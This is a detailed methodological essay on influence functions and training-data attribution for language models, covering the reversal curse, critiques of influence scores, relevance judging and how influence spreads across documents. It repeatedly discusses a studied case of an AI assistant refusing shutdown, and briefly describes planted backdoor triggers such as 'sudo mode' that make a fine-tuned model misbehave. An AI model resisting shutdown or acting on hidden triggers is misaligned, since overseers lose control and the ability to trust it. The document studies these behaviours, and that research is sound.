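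Putting the name first also reduced the influence significantly, although some remained. To find out why, Grosse and colleagues deleted the rest of the sentence, which said that Zorald Pfaff was the first president of Astrobia. The influence barely changed, so it came from the string "Zorald Pfaff" and not from the fact about him. The reversed sentence had therefore taught the model almost nothing about the relation.

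The same effect appeared in translation. For an English text followed by its Mandarin translation, most of the top 100 documents also had the English first. The researchers swapped the order in these documents and report that the influence fell by at least a factor of ten. In their printed example, the score drops from 0.116 to 0.030, only about fourfold. But a sequence with the Mandarin text alone scores 0.020, and subtracting that from both scores leaves 0.096 and 0.010, a drop of nearly tenfold.

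Grosse and colleagues suggest a mechanism in which a model uses its lower layers to process the words it has already read and its upper layers to predict the next word. Training on "George Washington was the first President" would change how the lower layers represent Washington, while answering the query requires the upper layers to produce his name. They also warn that models might learn to reverse facts through training processes that influence functions miss.

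Berglund, Tong and colleagues (2023) found the effect at about the same time without using influence scores. In *The Reversal Curse*, they fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-3 on invented facts about people, such as "Daphne Barrington is the director of 'A Journey Through Time'". Some facts put the name first and others put the description first, and each appeared in 30 paraphrases. The table shows how often the largest model, with 175 billion parameters, answered new questions correctly.

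| Order in the training text | Question in the same order | Question in the reverse order |
|---|---|---|
| Name, then description | 50.0% | 0.0% |
| Description, then name | 96.7% | 0.1% |

After the team trained the model on text that put the name first, they asked it for the name, and it gave the correct name no more probability than a random one. They also asked GPT-4, without further training, about the parents of 1,000 celebrities. It named a parent 79 percent of the time, but when given the parent, it named the celebrity child 33 percent of the time. That result is more tentative, because outsiders do not know how often each order appears in GPT-4's training data.

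Berglund and colleagues cite the influence results as independent support. They note that their own main experiment used fine-tuning and synthetic facts, while Grosse and colleagues relied on a series of approximations and on private models. These weaknesses hardly overlap, so the same error is unlikely to have produced both results. Berglund and colleagues also report that Zeyuan Allen-Zhu and Yuanzhi Li found a complete failure to reverse facts in models trained from scratch.

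Work from 2025 and 2026 has confirmed the effect but narrowed the conclusions it supports about language models. Coda-Forno, Wang and Chaudhry (2026), in *The Illusion of Latent Generalization*, tested it on four sets of facts. They trained the models on most facts in both directions, so that the models could learn that the relations were reversible, and on the rest in only one direction. With standard next-word training, accuracy on the reversed questions was still close to 0 percent.

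A different training objective raised accuracy on reversed questions to 99.5 percent on a simple synthetic set, 45.0 percent on invented celebrities and 16.7 percent on comparisons between nonsense words. The researchers placed a copy of each sentence, with some words hidden, before the full sentence, so that the model had to infer the missing words. Accuracy fell back to zero when training never hid the name that the reversed question asks for. Coda-Forno and colleagues also examined the models' internal representations and concluded that the models probably store the two directions as separate entries.

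In *Breaking the Reversal Curse in Autoregressive Language Models via Identity Bridge*, Ma, Huang and colleagues (2026) kept the usual training objective but added sentences such as "The name of Alice is Alice" to the data. These sentences contain no information about who is married to whom. A model with one billion parameters then answered up to 50 percent of reversed questions correctly, compared with almost none when it trained on the forward facts alone.

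They explain this with a proof about a simplified one-layer transformer. Gradient descent on such a model tends towards the weight matrix that fits the data with the smallest nuclear norm, a measure of the matrix's size and complexity. If the data contain only forward facts, that matrix gives every candidate answer to a reversed question the same score, which matches the finding that the right name was no more likely than a random one. If the data also map each name to itself, the matrix with the smallest norm scores the correct answer higher than the others.

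*Is the Reversal Curse a Binding Problem?* (2025) offers another explanation, that transformers have difficulty joining information from different parts of the network into a single concept. *A Theoretical Analysis of Why Masked Diffusion Models Mitigate the Reversal Curse* (2026) adds a caution about the tests, because "B is A" does not always follow from "A is B". Every robin is a bird, but a model that answered "robin" to every question about birds would be wrong. The invented facts about Zorald Pfaff avoid this problem, since only one person can be a country's first president.

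The claim that "language models cannot reverse facts" is too broad. This failure is well established for standard next-word training on facts that appear in only one direction, but changing the training objective or adding the right sentences to the training data reduces it, sometimes greatly. The influence experiments found the failure but could not have shown how easily a different training set would change it.

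### Why the word-order result is stronger

The role-play and word-order arguments both start from a pattern in the top documents. For word order, the researchers used the pattern to form a hypothesis, then tested it on sentences that differed only in word order. For role-play, the pattern suggested imitation and was also the main evidence for it. A pattern that prompted a hypothesis cannot independently test it, because the researchers already knew the pattern was there.

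The same kind of test would be possible for role-play. Grosse and colleagues note that once they have prepared a query, scoring new versions of a document takes very little compute. A researcher could rewrite the passage about Hal so that the computer calmly accepts being left behind, or so that a human sailor does the pleading, and see how the score changes. If only the pleading mattered, the sailor version should keep most of its influence. The test would show which feature of the passage the score depends on, but it would not prove that such passages caused the model's refusals.

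Like the argument against planning, the argument against memorisation relies on the absence of certain documents. It works because copying should concentrate influence in a few documents that a search can find, which planning need not do. A top-k list can therefore give good evidence against a cause that would produce a few very influential documents, but hardly any against a cause that draws a little from millions of documents. It is most useful for showing that something happens at all, or for suggesting an idea that someone then tests another way.

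### The critics' case

Some critics doubt that the scores are reliable enough even for this. The scores poorly predict the effects of retraining, and critics object that, for large language models, the main evidence that the scores are meaningful has been that the top documents look reasonable. That is a weak test, because people are good at finding connections between two texts.

Li, Zhao and colleagues set up tests with an expected answer in *Do Influence Functions Work on Large Language Models?* (2024; *Findings of EMNLP* 2025). They fine-tuned two open models with about 7 billion parameters each, Llama 2 and Mistral, using LoRA, which trains a small set of added parameters. They then compared three influence methods. DataInf and LiSSA approximate the curvature matrix, while the third compares raw gradients. They also included RepSim, which ignores gradients and ranks training examples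 by how similar the model's internal representation of each one is to that of the test text.

In the first task, they mixed 20 examples of harmful instructions with harmless ones and checked whether each method ranked a harmful example first for a harmful answer. In the second, they checked whether the top example belonged to the same class as the test item, such as the same emotion, grammatical transformation or type of arithmetic. In the third, they planted trigger phrases such as "sudo mode" that made the model misbehave, and checked whether the top example contained the same trigger. The table gives the percentage of correct top examples, with the range across the three influence methods.

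| Task | Llama 2, influence methods | Llama 2, RepSim | Mistral, influence methods | Mistral, RepSim |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful examples, half of the data | 92.5–95.0 | 97.5 | 82.5–92.5 | 100 |
| Harmful examples, 8% of the data | 0.1–7.3 | 97.7 | 10.0–21.2 | 96.0 |
| Emotions, five classes | 26.7–33.2 | 88.5 | 35.5–43.8 | 92.2 |
| Grammar, ten classes | 14.0–39.0 | 100 | 32.0–54.1 | 100 |
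| Arithmetic, ten classes | 98.0–99.0 | 100 | 94.0–96.0 | 100 |
| One trigger phrase | 72.0–73.0 | 100 | 79.0–82.0 | 100 |
| Five trigger phrases | 26.0–42.6 | 100 | 16.3–20.0 | 95.7 |

When harmful examples made up 8 percent of the data, all three influence methods did worse on Llama 2 than random guessing, which would have been right about 8 percent of the time. In one printed case, the model gave instructions for insider trading. DataInf ranked a text about recycling paper first, and the other two influence methods ranked an explanation of linear regression first. RepSim ranked instructions for identity theft first, but it was much less reliable below first place. On Mistral, also with 8 percent harmful examples, only 16.1 percent of those examples appeared among its top 20 or so results.

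The arithmetic row shows why Li and colleagues distrust earlier successes. Every method does well on arithmetic, including raw gradients, so anyone who tested only arithmetic would conclude that influence functions work. Li and colleagues argue that the earlier successes probably came from the choice of case studies rather than from accurate influence estimates. If so, a figure showing a well-matched passage could be accurate for one query but a poor guide to others.

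They give three reasons for the failures. First, the curvature correction may do almost nothing. When the curvature matrix is zero in most directions, adding the damping term and inverting it gives something close to a constant multiple of the identity matrix, which amounts to using raw gradients. Second, they found that the influence methods gave unstable results as fine-tuning went on. Third, they argue that changes in parameters do not track changes in behaviour. Fine-tuning Llama 2 on harmless text and on harmful text moved its parameters by the same distance, 0.13 on their measure, but the harmless text raised the model's rate of harmful replies by 0.24 percentage points and the harmful text by 90.71.

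### What defenders can reply

A defender of the 2023 results can first point out that Li and colleagues studied small fine-tuning sets without EK-FAC, whereas Grosse and colleagues applied EK-FAC to pretraining data. Grosse and colleagues had warned that fine-tuning is harder to analyse, because the final parameters depend heavily on tendencies of the training algorithm that influence functions do not model. On this view, the failures confirm a known limit and provide little evidence about pretrained models.

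This reply is only partly convincing. LiSSA performed badly in Li and colleagues' tests, but it had matched the accuracy of EK-FAC when Grosse and colleagues compared the two in 2023. However, in Li and colleagues' tests LiSSA gave almost the same results as raw gradients, which had done clearly worse than both methods in the 2023 comparison. The curvature correction that mattered in 2023 seems to have had almost no effect in the later tests. Those tests are therefore poor evidence about EK-FAC on pretraining data, but they are a good reason for caution when using these methods on fine-tuned models.

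Defenders can also question the expected answers. Li and colleagues assume that the most influential example for a sad sentence is another sad sentence. That is plausible, but similar examples are not necessarily influential, and RepSim has an advantage in any test that rewards similarity. The objection is weaker for the harmful examples. Llama 2 gave harmful replies to 0.48 percent of test prompts after training on harmless text alone, and to 90.48 percent after training on the mixture. The harmful examples clearly caused the change, so a method that ranks a text on recycling above them is wrong.

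The critics' weakest argument is the one about parameter distance. An influence score depends on the direction the parameters move as well as the distance, so it allows for two changes of equal size having very different effects on an answer.

The word-order result is the best reply to the objection that the case studies were a lucky choice. Grosse and colleagues used influence scores to predict that a reversed statement would teach a model almost nothing about the fact it states, and Berglund and colleagues found the same failure by training other models and asking them questions. Luck does not easily explain that agreement. It supports the scores for short factual statements whose wording the researchers controlled, which is very different from ranking ten million documents by their influence on a model's refusal to be shut down.

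## Single examples and counts over many queries

A ranking for one refusal cannot show how often a model draws on fiction or any other kind of document. To learn that, researchers have to run the same procedure on many queries and count how often each kind ranks near the top.

In qualitative reporting, researchers print documents from the top of a ranking and describe how they relate to the query. In aggregate reporting, they fix a criterion, such as "the document contains the answer", and count the queries or documents that meet it. Anyone who reads the passage about Hal can see where it resembles the assistant's refusal and can dispute Grosse and colleagues' interpretation, but cannot tell whether a hundred other queries would produce anything similar. A count shows how often the criterion is met, but readers can't see whether each hit was a perfect match or a marginal one and have to trust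 whoever decided.

### Answers and procedures in the top documents

If a model retrieves solutions from memory, documents that contain the solution to a query should rank high for that query. Ruis and colleagues looked for such documents among the top 500 for each query, or 0.01 percent of the 5 million they scored. For the 20 slope questions, they also searched the top 100 for documents that show how to calculate a slope in code or mathematical notation. Before both searches, they divided each score by the size of the document's gradient to reduce noise, then re-ranked the lists.

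| What they looked for | Where | 7B model | 35B model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answer to a factual query | Top 500 | 55% of queries | 30% of queries |
| Answer to a reasoning query | Top 500 | 7.4% of queries | None |
| Method for calculating a slope | Top 100 | 16 of 20 queries | 20 of 20 queries |

The factual percentages correspond to 22 and 12 queries out of 40. Some answers appear in several documents, so Ruis and colleagues found answers 30 times in total for the smaller model and 15 times for the larger. For the question about the world's tallest mountain, the answer appears at ranks 1, 4, 6 and 7, and the top document is a list of trivia with almost the same question. The 7.4 percent is harder to interpret, because they also write that they found answers to the smaller model's reasoning questions twice, and two out of 40 is 5 percent.

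Even if the 40 factual questions were a random sample, a count of 22 would be compatible with a true rate from about 40 to 69 percent. The drop from 55 to 30 percent is also weak evidence about the effect of model size, because the two models share only 16 of their factual questions. The larger model's questions are more obscure (one is about the year the Beinecke Library opened), and the researchers think this explains the drop. The model also answered half of the factual questions incorrectly. A text with the correct answer has no obvious reason to rank high for an incorrect completion, so including these questions probably lowers the factual rate.

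The researchers found the answers in three stages:

1. They wrote keywords for each query and searched the top 100 documents for them. For the tallest mountain, the keywords included "highest", "Mount Everest" and "8848". For the equation 5x + 21 = 91, a program generated dozens of keywords, from "91 - 21 = 70" down to the bare number "5". A single match made a document a candidate, so most candidates were false alarms, and the researchers read through them by hand.
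2. They gave every document in the top 500, together with its query, to Command R+, a larger Cohere model with about 100 billion parameters, and asked whether the document contained the answer. The instructions listed what to accept. For 4 + 2 = 6, a calculation in words or in the reverse order counted, but 6 − 2 = 4 did not.
3. They read the documents that Command R+ had marked, and checked that it had found every answer they had already found by hand.

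This procedure guards well against false hits because a person read each one, but it can miss answers in documents that neither the keywords nor Command R+ flagged, since nobody read those. For example, the keywords were mostly English, and the researchers expect that they missed most factual answers in other languages. They happened to find such answers eight times for the smaller model and four times for the larger, including a Portuguese news item about a climber on Everest.

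The criterion was looser for reasoning than for facts, so it does not explain the low count for reasoning. A factual answer had to appear whole in one document, while the steps of a calculation could come from several. If one document contained 7 − 4 = 3 and another contained 3 × 7 = 21, the pair counted as an answer to (7 − 4) × 7. Both reasoning answers found for the smaller model were pieced together this way.

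The difference between reasoning and factual questions could still arise because the documents contain few answers to the reasoning questions. To check, Ruis and colleagues also searched a random part of the 5 million documents. For the smaller model, they found 43 documents with the answer to a step in a reasoning question, and only 9 of these ranked in the top 0.02 percent. Of 73 documents with factual answers, 35 ranked that high. For the larger model, 4 of 7 documents with reasoning steps and 15 of 17 with factual answers did. These shares are probably too high, because the researchers searched the top of each ranking more thoroughly than the rest, but that bias affects both kinds of question. The contrast therefore supports their view that models rely less on stored answers when they calculate.

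Outside the top documents, the researchers found only one more complete solution for the smaller model, split between the documents ranked 896,542nd and 4,997,351st. They found none for the larger model at any rank. The larger model's count of zero therefore can't show that it doesn't rely on complete solutions, since the scanned documents may have contained almost none. The counts for single steps are better evidence.

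### Fifty-one hits from eight documents

The slope counts involve very few documents, although they look stronger than the answer counts. Across the larger model's 20 queries, documents with a method for calculating slopes appeared in the top 100 a total of 51 times, but only 8 distinct documents account for those appearances. Each of the eight appears for about six queries on average, and at least one must appear for seven or more. A single document in the top 100 for every query would be enough to give the result of 20 out of 20.

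The smaller model has 38 hits from 18 documents. The evidence looks better for the larger model when counting hits, but better for the smaller one when counting distinct documents. Across both models, Ruis and colleagues identified 7 documents with code and 13 with equations, so at least six documents appear on both models' lists.

The queries are not independent either, since they differ only in the numbers. For one pair, the larger model's two answers are also identical except for the numbers, and the influence scores of all 5 million documents for the two queries have a correlation of 0.89. Survey statisticians adjust for this kind of repetition with the formula

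$$
n_{\text{eff}}=\frac{n}{1+(n-1)\rho}
$$

where n is the number of cases and ρ is the correlation between the results of any two of them. Suppose that the chance of a hit on one slope query has a correlation of 0.5 with the chance of a hit on another. The 20 queries would then carry about as much information as two independent ones.

How much the repetition matters depends on the claim. Ruis and colleagues argue that a model applying a procedure should draw on the same documents whatever the numbers in the question, so the repeated appearance of the same eight documents is evidence for that claim. For the broader claim that procedural text drives mathematical reasoning, the sample is only eight documents about one school exercise.

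A document can also recur because it broadly resembles the queries. One worksheet on the order of operations ranks second for the query (5 − 3) × 12, and it counts as containing part of the answer because it includes the step 5 − 3 = 2. But the same worksheet is in the top ten for 11 of the 20 arithmetic queries, most of which do not need that step. It would probably rank high even without that step, because it resembles arithmetic exercises in general.

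The researchers report no comparable count of distinct documents for the other reasoning tasks, but they do report how Command R+ labelled the top 500 documents for each reasoning query. For linear equations, it used one label far more than any other, 13,434 times, for mathematics that contains linear equations without solving them. It used the label for mathematics that solves such an equation for a variable 2,415 times. The strongest count of documents containing a procedure therefore comes from the task with the clearest pattern.

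These label counts are also hard to convert into numbers of documents. Twenty queries with 500 documents each make 10,000 query-document pairs, but the label "other types of maths" has a count of 10,787 for the smaller model's slope queries, so the table must count some pairs more than once or merge several labels.

Reporting the eight documents as one group would avoid overstating the evidence and may also suit the people who would use such results. Nguyen, Bertram and colleagues (2024), in *Towards User-Focused Research in Training Data Attribution for Human-Centered Explainable AI*, interviewed ten people who work with machine learning systems, surveyed 31 model developers, and found a general preference for attributing behaviour to groups of training examples over single ones.

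### Relevance as a measurement

Two readers will usually agree on whether a document contains the height of Mount Everest, but less often on whether it is relevant to a model's refusal to be shut down. How informative a relevance judgement is depends on how often the same person or model would also call an unrelated document relevant. For example, Ruis and colleagues used Command R+ to label documents, found that it applied the label "reasoning traces" to almost any document, and dropped the results for that label.

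Grosse and colleagues hired human judges through the data-labelling company Surge AI. The workers saw seven queries, each with the six highest-scoring documents for each of three model sizes, or 126 documents in all. They summarised each document and described in about a sentence how it related to the query. The researchers report that the workers found a majority of the documents relevant, but they don't give a number.

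They do publish every description. In a count of these, the workers named no link for only 15 of the 126 documents. One of the 15 was for the 52-billion-parameter model, and seven each were for the models with 6.4 billion and 810 million parameters. That fits the claim that the largest model draws on more closely related text, but the workers still found a link for 35 of the 42 documents for the smallest model.

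Some of the links are very weak. One worker connected a word problem about babysitting wages to a piece of JavaScript because the code contains many dollar signs. Another connected a question about firing a bullet to an article on photography because photographers also take "shots". For the query on measuring inflation, a worker pointed out that a NASA report describes how lava flows inflate. These replies are sensible given the instructions, which said that the documents came from a chatbot's training data and might have influenced it. The instructions asked the workers to explain why and how, and warned that "some connections might be subtle". The workers could call a document irrelevant, but the rest of the instructions led them to expect a connection.

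Neither the instructions nor the published tables include any random pairs. Every document the workers described was one of the top six, so nobody can tell how many links they would have found between a query and a document with no influence on it.

Blind mixing would show how often workers find a link between a query and a random document. The researchers would draw documents at random from the same scan, shuffle them with the top documents and tell the workers that some pairs were unrelated, without saying which. If workers then found a link for 30 of 42 random documents, the smallest model's 35 of 42 would be very weak evidence of a connection, but if they found one for only 5, it would be strong evidence. Giving each pair to two workers would also show how much the result depends on the worker.

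More recent work has replaced the crowdworkers with a language model, which makes it possible to judge far more queries. In *LoRIF*, Li, Le and colleagues (2026) present a method of the same name that computes influence scores with fewer resources, and compare it with an earlier method, LoGRA. To avoid relying only on selected examples, they drew 1,000 prompts per model at random from a separate fine-tuning dataset and used the model's own responses as the completions. The models were OLMo-3-7B and Apertus-70B, both open, and the ranked examples were 2.2 million and 3.8 million, respectively, from the models' fine-tuning data.

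Claude Haiku 4.5, a small Anthropic model, then scored the top-ranked example from each method on a scale from 1 (completely irrelevant) to 5 (nearly identical to the query or directly corresponding to it).

| Result of the judging | OLMo-3-7B | Apertus-70B |
|---|---|---|
| Average score of LoRIF's top example | 3.04 | 2.91 |
| Average score of LoGRA's top example | 2.49 | 2.24 |
| Queries where the judge preferred LoRIF | 35.1% | 40.8% |
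| Queries where the judge preferred LoGRA | 8.0% | 9.1% |
| Queries with no preference | 56.9% | 50.1% |

The gaps between the methods, 0.55 and 0.67 on a five-point scale, are too large to be due to chance, because the standard error of an average over 1,000 queries is at most 0.06. When the judge preferred one method, it chose LoRIF about four times out of five, but it had no preference for at least half of the queries. A figure that showed only a few clear wins would therefore exaggerate how often the choice of method matters.

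The averages show how good a typical top example is, which selected figures cannot do. They are close to 3, the middle of the scale. An average of 3 can come from 1,000 middling examples or from an even mix of perfect matches and irrelevant ones, and the two cases would justify very different degrees of trust in any single printed example. The full distribution of scores therefore matters more than the average. Li, Le and colleagues include it in an appendix, along with the judge's prompt and cases where the method failed.

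The test measures relevance, not influence, so the researchers test the effect on the models separately. They acknowledge that their large experiments cover fine-tuning data rather than full pretraining corpora. Fine-tuning examples are mostly prompts with responses, like the queries, so a good match is probably easier to find among them than among millions of novels, forum threads and web pages.

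### One neuron with several meanings

Researchers who study the internals of language models ran into a similar problem with another kind of top-k list. To learn what a neuron responds to, they often collect the sentences that activate it most and look for a common theme. In *An Interpretability Illusion for BERT*, Bolukbasi, Pearce and colleagues (2021) did this for BERT, an early language model from Google, on four text datasets.

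For neuron 221, the top sentences from the question site Quora were about the meaning of songs. In a set of passages from Wikipedia, they began with the date of a historical event. In a collection of novels, they described people taking things out of briefcases, pockets and coats. Each list looked coherent, so a researcher who used only one collection would have felt sure of what the neuron responded to. Across the four collections, the neurons the team examined averaged 2.5 distinct patterns each.

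The team also mixed the sets blindly, which the crowdworker study did not do. Annotators saw sets of ten sentences and knew which collection the sentences came from, but not how the team had chosen them. Some sets contained the top sentences for a neuron, some contained the top sentences for a random direction (an arbitrary weighted mix of all the neurons), and the rest contained random sentences. Two annotators judged each set.

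| Source of the ten sentences | Sets | Both annotators saw a pattern | Annotators disagreed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Top sentences for a neuron | 25 | 80% | 8% |
| Top sentences for a random direction | 33 | 82% | 18% |
| Random sentences | 29 | 14% | 38% |

The patterns at the top of the lists are real, since they are far more common there than among random sentences. However, at least one annotator saw a pattern in 15 of the 29 random sets, so in a study with one judge per item, many of the reported patterns can be noise. Arbitrary directions also produced patterns as often as neurons did. A coherent theme in a top-k list is therefore poor evidence that the model has a corresponding concept.

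Bolukbasi and colleagues trace much of the effect to how BERT arranges sentences. It places similar sentences close together, so the top sentences in almost any ranking come from a cluster of related ones, and each collection has its own clusters. The same outliers also recur across the top lists. In the Quora data, the 1 percent of sentences furthest from the others took up 48 percent of the places in these lists, and one question about a Snoop Dogg lyric appeared in the lists of 56 neurons.

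In an influence ranking, the query corresponds to the neuron and the scanned documents correspond to the text collection. A shared theme among the top documents may therefore reflect which documents were scanned as well as how the model works. The parallel is imperfect because a query, unlike a neuron, has a meaning that gives readers some idea of what a related document should look like.

To avoid the illusion, the team examined the whole range of activation, not only the top. They sorted each collection's sentences into five equal groups by a neuron's activation, from lowest to highest, and counted how often each of 915 common words occurred in each group. If a word becomes steadily more or less frequent across the five groups, the neuron probably tracks something connected with that word. Within a single collection, between 23 and 30 percent of neuron-word pairs showed such a trend, compared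 with the 1.7 percent expected by chance. Only 1.9 percent showed one in all four collections. The neurons therefore carry some consistent information, but many of the trends found in one collection do not hold across all four.

Researchers could do something similar for influence by printing documents from rank 1, rank 1,000 and rank 1,000,000 side by side, to show whether resemblance to the query fades gradually or stops after the first few documents. Ruis and colleagues do a little of this. For the query (5 + 4) × 2, they print the 2,140th-ranked document, a forum post about a number puzzle that contains the step 5 + 4 = 9.

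### Who chose the queries, the criterion and k

Even a careful count depends on three choices that the researchers make before they start counting.

A percentage describes only the population its queries came from. Li, Le and colleagues drew their prompts at random, so they could not favour queries with impressive results, but their averages still describe one dataset of prompts. Ruis and colleagues selected their queries by hand or by type. Half of the reasoning queries for each model are slope problems, so a rate "for reasoning" is largely a rate for slope problems.

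The criterion can also account for part of the result. A document that gives the formula for a slope can count as a hit for all 20 slope queries, while a document that works out one calculation can usually count for only one. Procedures would therefore tend to appear more often than answers even if the model relied on both equally. Telling whether the difference comes from the criterion or the model requires knowing how common each kind of document is in the scan, and what the lists look like for control queries.

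Whether a document counts as a hit depends on k. The forum post at rank 2,140 is a miss for a top 500 but a hit for a top 5,000. Ruis and colleagues searched the top 500 for answers but the top 100 for procedures, so the two sets of counts are not directly comparable. They used five values of k, from 50 to 500,000, to examine which sources the documents came from, but they give only one for slope procedures. A reader therefore can't tell whether the smaller model's 16 queries out of 20 would fall to 3 in the top 10 or rise to 20 in the top 200.

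## How influence is spread across documents

The choice of k also determines how much of the total influence a list covers. A list of the top ten documents would be a nearly complete account of a reply's sources if those ten held almost all the influence, but it would leave out most of the influence if millions of documents each contributed a little.

### The size of a single score

Grosse and colleagues plotted the highest influence scores from the 52-billion-parameter model for eight queries. Scores above 0.1 are rare, and no document reaches 1. The document they printed for the paperclips query scores 0.075, so one more copy of it in the training data would raise the probability of the whole reply by about 8 percent (e^0.075 ≈ 1.078).

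Grosse and colleagues compare these scores with the information content of the replies, which is much larger than 1 nat. The reply to the shutdown request has 58 words, so if each word carried about one nat, a document scoring 0.075 would supply roughly a thousandth of the total. They conclude that the model learned these replies from the combined effect of many documents.

That conclusion is plausible, but small scores alone do not establish it. Even an exact copy of a text, such as the opening sentence of *Anna Karenina*, scores low once the model has learned that text. A low score can mean that many different documents contributed, or that the model has little left to learn from one text. The first explanation fits the shutdown reply better, because the researchers found no near-copy of it.

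The eight plots also cover only the largest model. The paper's appendix lists top scores for smaller models, including scores for documents that the researchers' filter marks as spurious.

| Query | 810 million | 6.4 billion | 52 billion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bullet fired without air resistance | 0.366 | 0.454 | 0.061 |
| Frodo and Mount Doom | 0.409 | 0.715 | 0.119 |
| Measuring inflation | 0.190 | 0.195 | 0.055 |
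| First US president | 0.107 | 0.061 | 0.014 |
| Babysitting wages | 9.924 | 0.456 | 0.375 |
| Binary search code | 0.277 | 0.066 | 0.027 |

In every row, the largest model has the lowest top score. Part of the gap may come from how much text each model trained on, because one copy of a document is a smaller fraction of a larger training set. The finding that no document scores above 1 holds for the largest model on eight queries but fails for the smallest model on the babysitting problem.

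### Heavy tails

Influence scores are distributed more like wealth, which has a heavy tail, than like height. Among 500 adults, the richest may own more than the other 499 together, while the tallest is rarely more than a quarter taller than the average.

A power law is a common description of such a tail. Under a power law, doubling the score always cuts the number of documents above it by the same factor, so a plot of that number against the score is a straight line when both axes are logarithmic. Grosse and colleagues scored 5 million unfiltered sequences and fitted curves to the top 500 (0.01 percent) for each query. For most queries, a power law fitted better than exponential, Weibull and four other curves. They did not include the log-normal, which can be hard to tell from a power law.

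The researchers also ran a goodness-of-fit test. It measures the largest gap between the data and the fitted curve, then counts how often random samples from that curve produce a gap at least as large. If 10 percent of samples or fewer do, the power law is a poor description. The result was 92 percent for the shutdown query, but 1 percent for both the water query and the "objective" query. The researchers count the last two as rejections of the power law. The "superintelligent" query is exactly at the 10 percent threshold.

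A power law with a smaller exponent α has a heavier tail. The fitted α was 2.1 for a second paperclips query ("paperclips_large"), 2.28 for shutdown and 2.57 for water. Grosse and colleagues point out that these three fitted curves have an infinite standard deviation. The standard deviation of the scores would never converge as the scan grew, because a document would occasionally score far above all the previous ones.

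### The share held by the top ten of 500

The exponent also gives an estimate of how much of the tail a short list covers. Suppose the number of documents at score x is proportional to x^(−α), and let x_p be the score that a fraction p of the tail exceeds. The share of the tail's summed influence held by that top fraction is

$$
\frac{\int_{x_p}^{\infty} x\cdot x^{-\alpha}\,dx}{\int_{x_{\min}}^{\infty} x\cdot x^{-\alpha}\,dx}=p^{(\alpha-2)/(\alpha-1)}
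$$

For ten documents out of 500, p is 0.02. If all 500 had the same score, ten of them would hold 2 percent.

The paper uses α in two inconsistent ways. Its statement about infinite standard deviations is correct only if α is the exponent in the formula above, which means the fraction of documents scoring above x should fall as x^(−(α−1)). But the paper's cumulative formula gives x^(−α). Under that formula, the share would be p^((α−1)/α).

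| Query | α | Share of the top ten, following the statement about moments | Share of the top ten, following the printed formula |
|---|---|---|---|
| Paperclips, second version | 2.1 | 70% | 13% |
| Shutdown | 2.28 | 42% | 11% |
| Water | 2.57 | 24% | 9% |

The higher figures fit the paper's text better, because the printed formula would give all three curves a finite standard deviation, which contradicts what the researchers write. But they are probably too high for an actual list, because the integral includes enormous scores that the curve allows but a sample of 500 seldom contains. If 500 scores lay exactly on each curve at evenly spaced ranks, the top ten would hold about 36, 26 and 18 percent. The figures for water also rest on a fit that the researchers' own test rejects.

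All of these percentages are shares of the influence of the top 500 documents, which are one in ten thousand of those scored, so 42 percent here is very different from 42 percent of all influence.

### From the tail to the whole scan

Grosse and colleagues added up the positive influence scores of all the documents they scanned for the 22-billion-parameter model. The top 1 percent of documents accounted for between 12 and 52 percent of the total, depending on the query. In a scan of 5 million documents, someone who read that top 1 percent would read 50,000 documents and still miss between 48 and 88 percent of the positive influence.

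Together with the tail shares, these figures put a rough ceiling on how much of the total influence a printed list of ten documents can hold. Suppose the top 1 percent of documents holds 52 percent of the influence, the highest figure reported, and the top 500 documents hold all of that. This must overstate their share, because the other 49,500 documents in the top 1 percent hold some too. If ten documents have 42 percent of that influence, they have about 22 percent of the total, and if they have 11 percent of it, they have less than 6 percent of the total. The calculation mixes results from two models, so it gives only an order of magnitude, and the true share is probably far below either ceiling.

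The researchers call their 12-to-52-percent figure "a very crude measure" because it leaves out the negative scores. Many small scores may push a completion's probability up and down almost at random and largely cancel out, in which case adding up only the positive ones counts half of that noise as real influence. Suppose a million documents each score either +0.001 or −0.001 by chance, and 100 others each score 0.1. The positive scores sum to about 510, and the 100 documents contribute 10 of that, or 2 percent. When the negative scores are included, the random scores nearly cancel, and almost all of the net total of about 10 comes from the 100 documents. Grosse and colleagues therefore suspect that their figure understates the concentration, and they know of no good way to correct it.

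Overestimates and outliers at the top of a ranking have the opposite effect, making the leading documents look more dominant than they are. For example, the text about a German politician accounts for 28 percent of the summed influence of the smallest model's top six documents for the babysitting problem. A steep ranking is therefore not evidence that the model drew on a particular relevant source.

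A printed list can show the strongest single contributors and still mislead readers about which kind of text mattered most. Suppose ten science fiction stories each score 0.08, for a total of 0.8, and 20,000 forum posts about wanting to keep a job or a home each score 0.001, for a total of 20. The forum posts would have 25 times the influence of the stories, but none would come near the top ten. When Grosse and colleagues write that role-playing is influenced "primarily" by descriptions of similar behaviour, they are making a claim about a share of influence, and supporting it would require adding up the scores of every such document in the scan.

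### Factual questions against reasoning questions

Ruis and colleagues used the spread of influence to compare two kinds of question. They reasoned that a few documents should have a large influence when a model looks up a stored answer, while many should each have a small influence when it applies a general procedure. To measure the spread, they added up the positive scores per nat of completion, starting from the top of each ranking.

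At almost any depth, total influence was lower for reasoning questions than for most factual ones, and it varied less among reasoning questions. Both differences were larger for the 35-billion-parameter model, even when the researchers compared only the questions that both models had answered. They infer that a model relies less on each document when it reasons, and draws on a more general set of documents. They argue that for factual questions, whether the scan includes the few documents that matter depends more on chance.

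The larger model's scores per nat were also higher overall than the smaller model's, whereas in the raw scores of Grosse and colleagues, the largest model had the lowest top scores. The units may explain part of this difference, because a larger model often assigns a higher probability to its own completion. The completion then has less information content, and dividing by a smaller number raises the score.

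How quickly scores fall with rank complicates the inference. Ruis and colleagues plotted score against rank for each query's top 500 documents on logarithmic axes and fitted a straight line. A steeper slope means that more of the influence comes from the highest-ranked documents. The table gives the average slopes for queries the model answered correctly and for those it answered incorrectly.

| Question type | 7B, right | 7B, wrong | 35B, right | 35B, wrong |
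|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reasoning | −0.36 | −0.33 | −0.36 | −0.38 |
| Factual | −0.34 | −0.34 | −0.32 | −0.34 |

For the 35-billion-parameter model, the slopes are steeper for reasoning than for facts, so influence on reasoning is more concentrated relative to its own total. A model that retrieves facts from a few documents should show the opposite. Ruis and colleagues suggest that a fact may have to appear many times in training before a model memorises it, which would spread the influence over many documents. In support, they note that the answer to a factual question often appears several times among the top 500 documents.

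The difference is small, however. With a slope of −s, the top ten of 500 documents hold a share of about 0.02^(1−s), which is 8 percent for a slope of −0.36 and 7 percent for −0.32. Both are close to the 9 to 13 percent that Grosse and colleagues' printed formula gives, and well below the 24 to 70 percent that the other convention gives. The models, queries and fitting methods differ, so this comparison does not settle which convention their exponents follow, but it is a reason not to rely on the higher figures.

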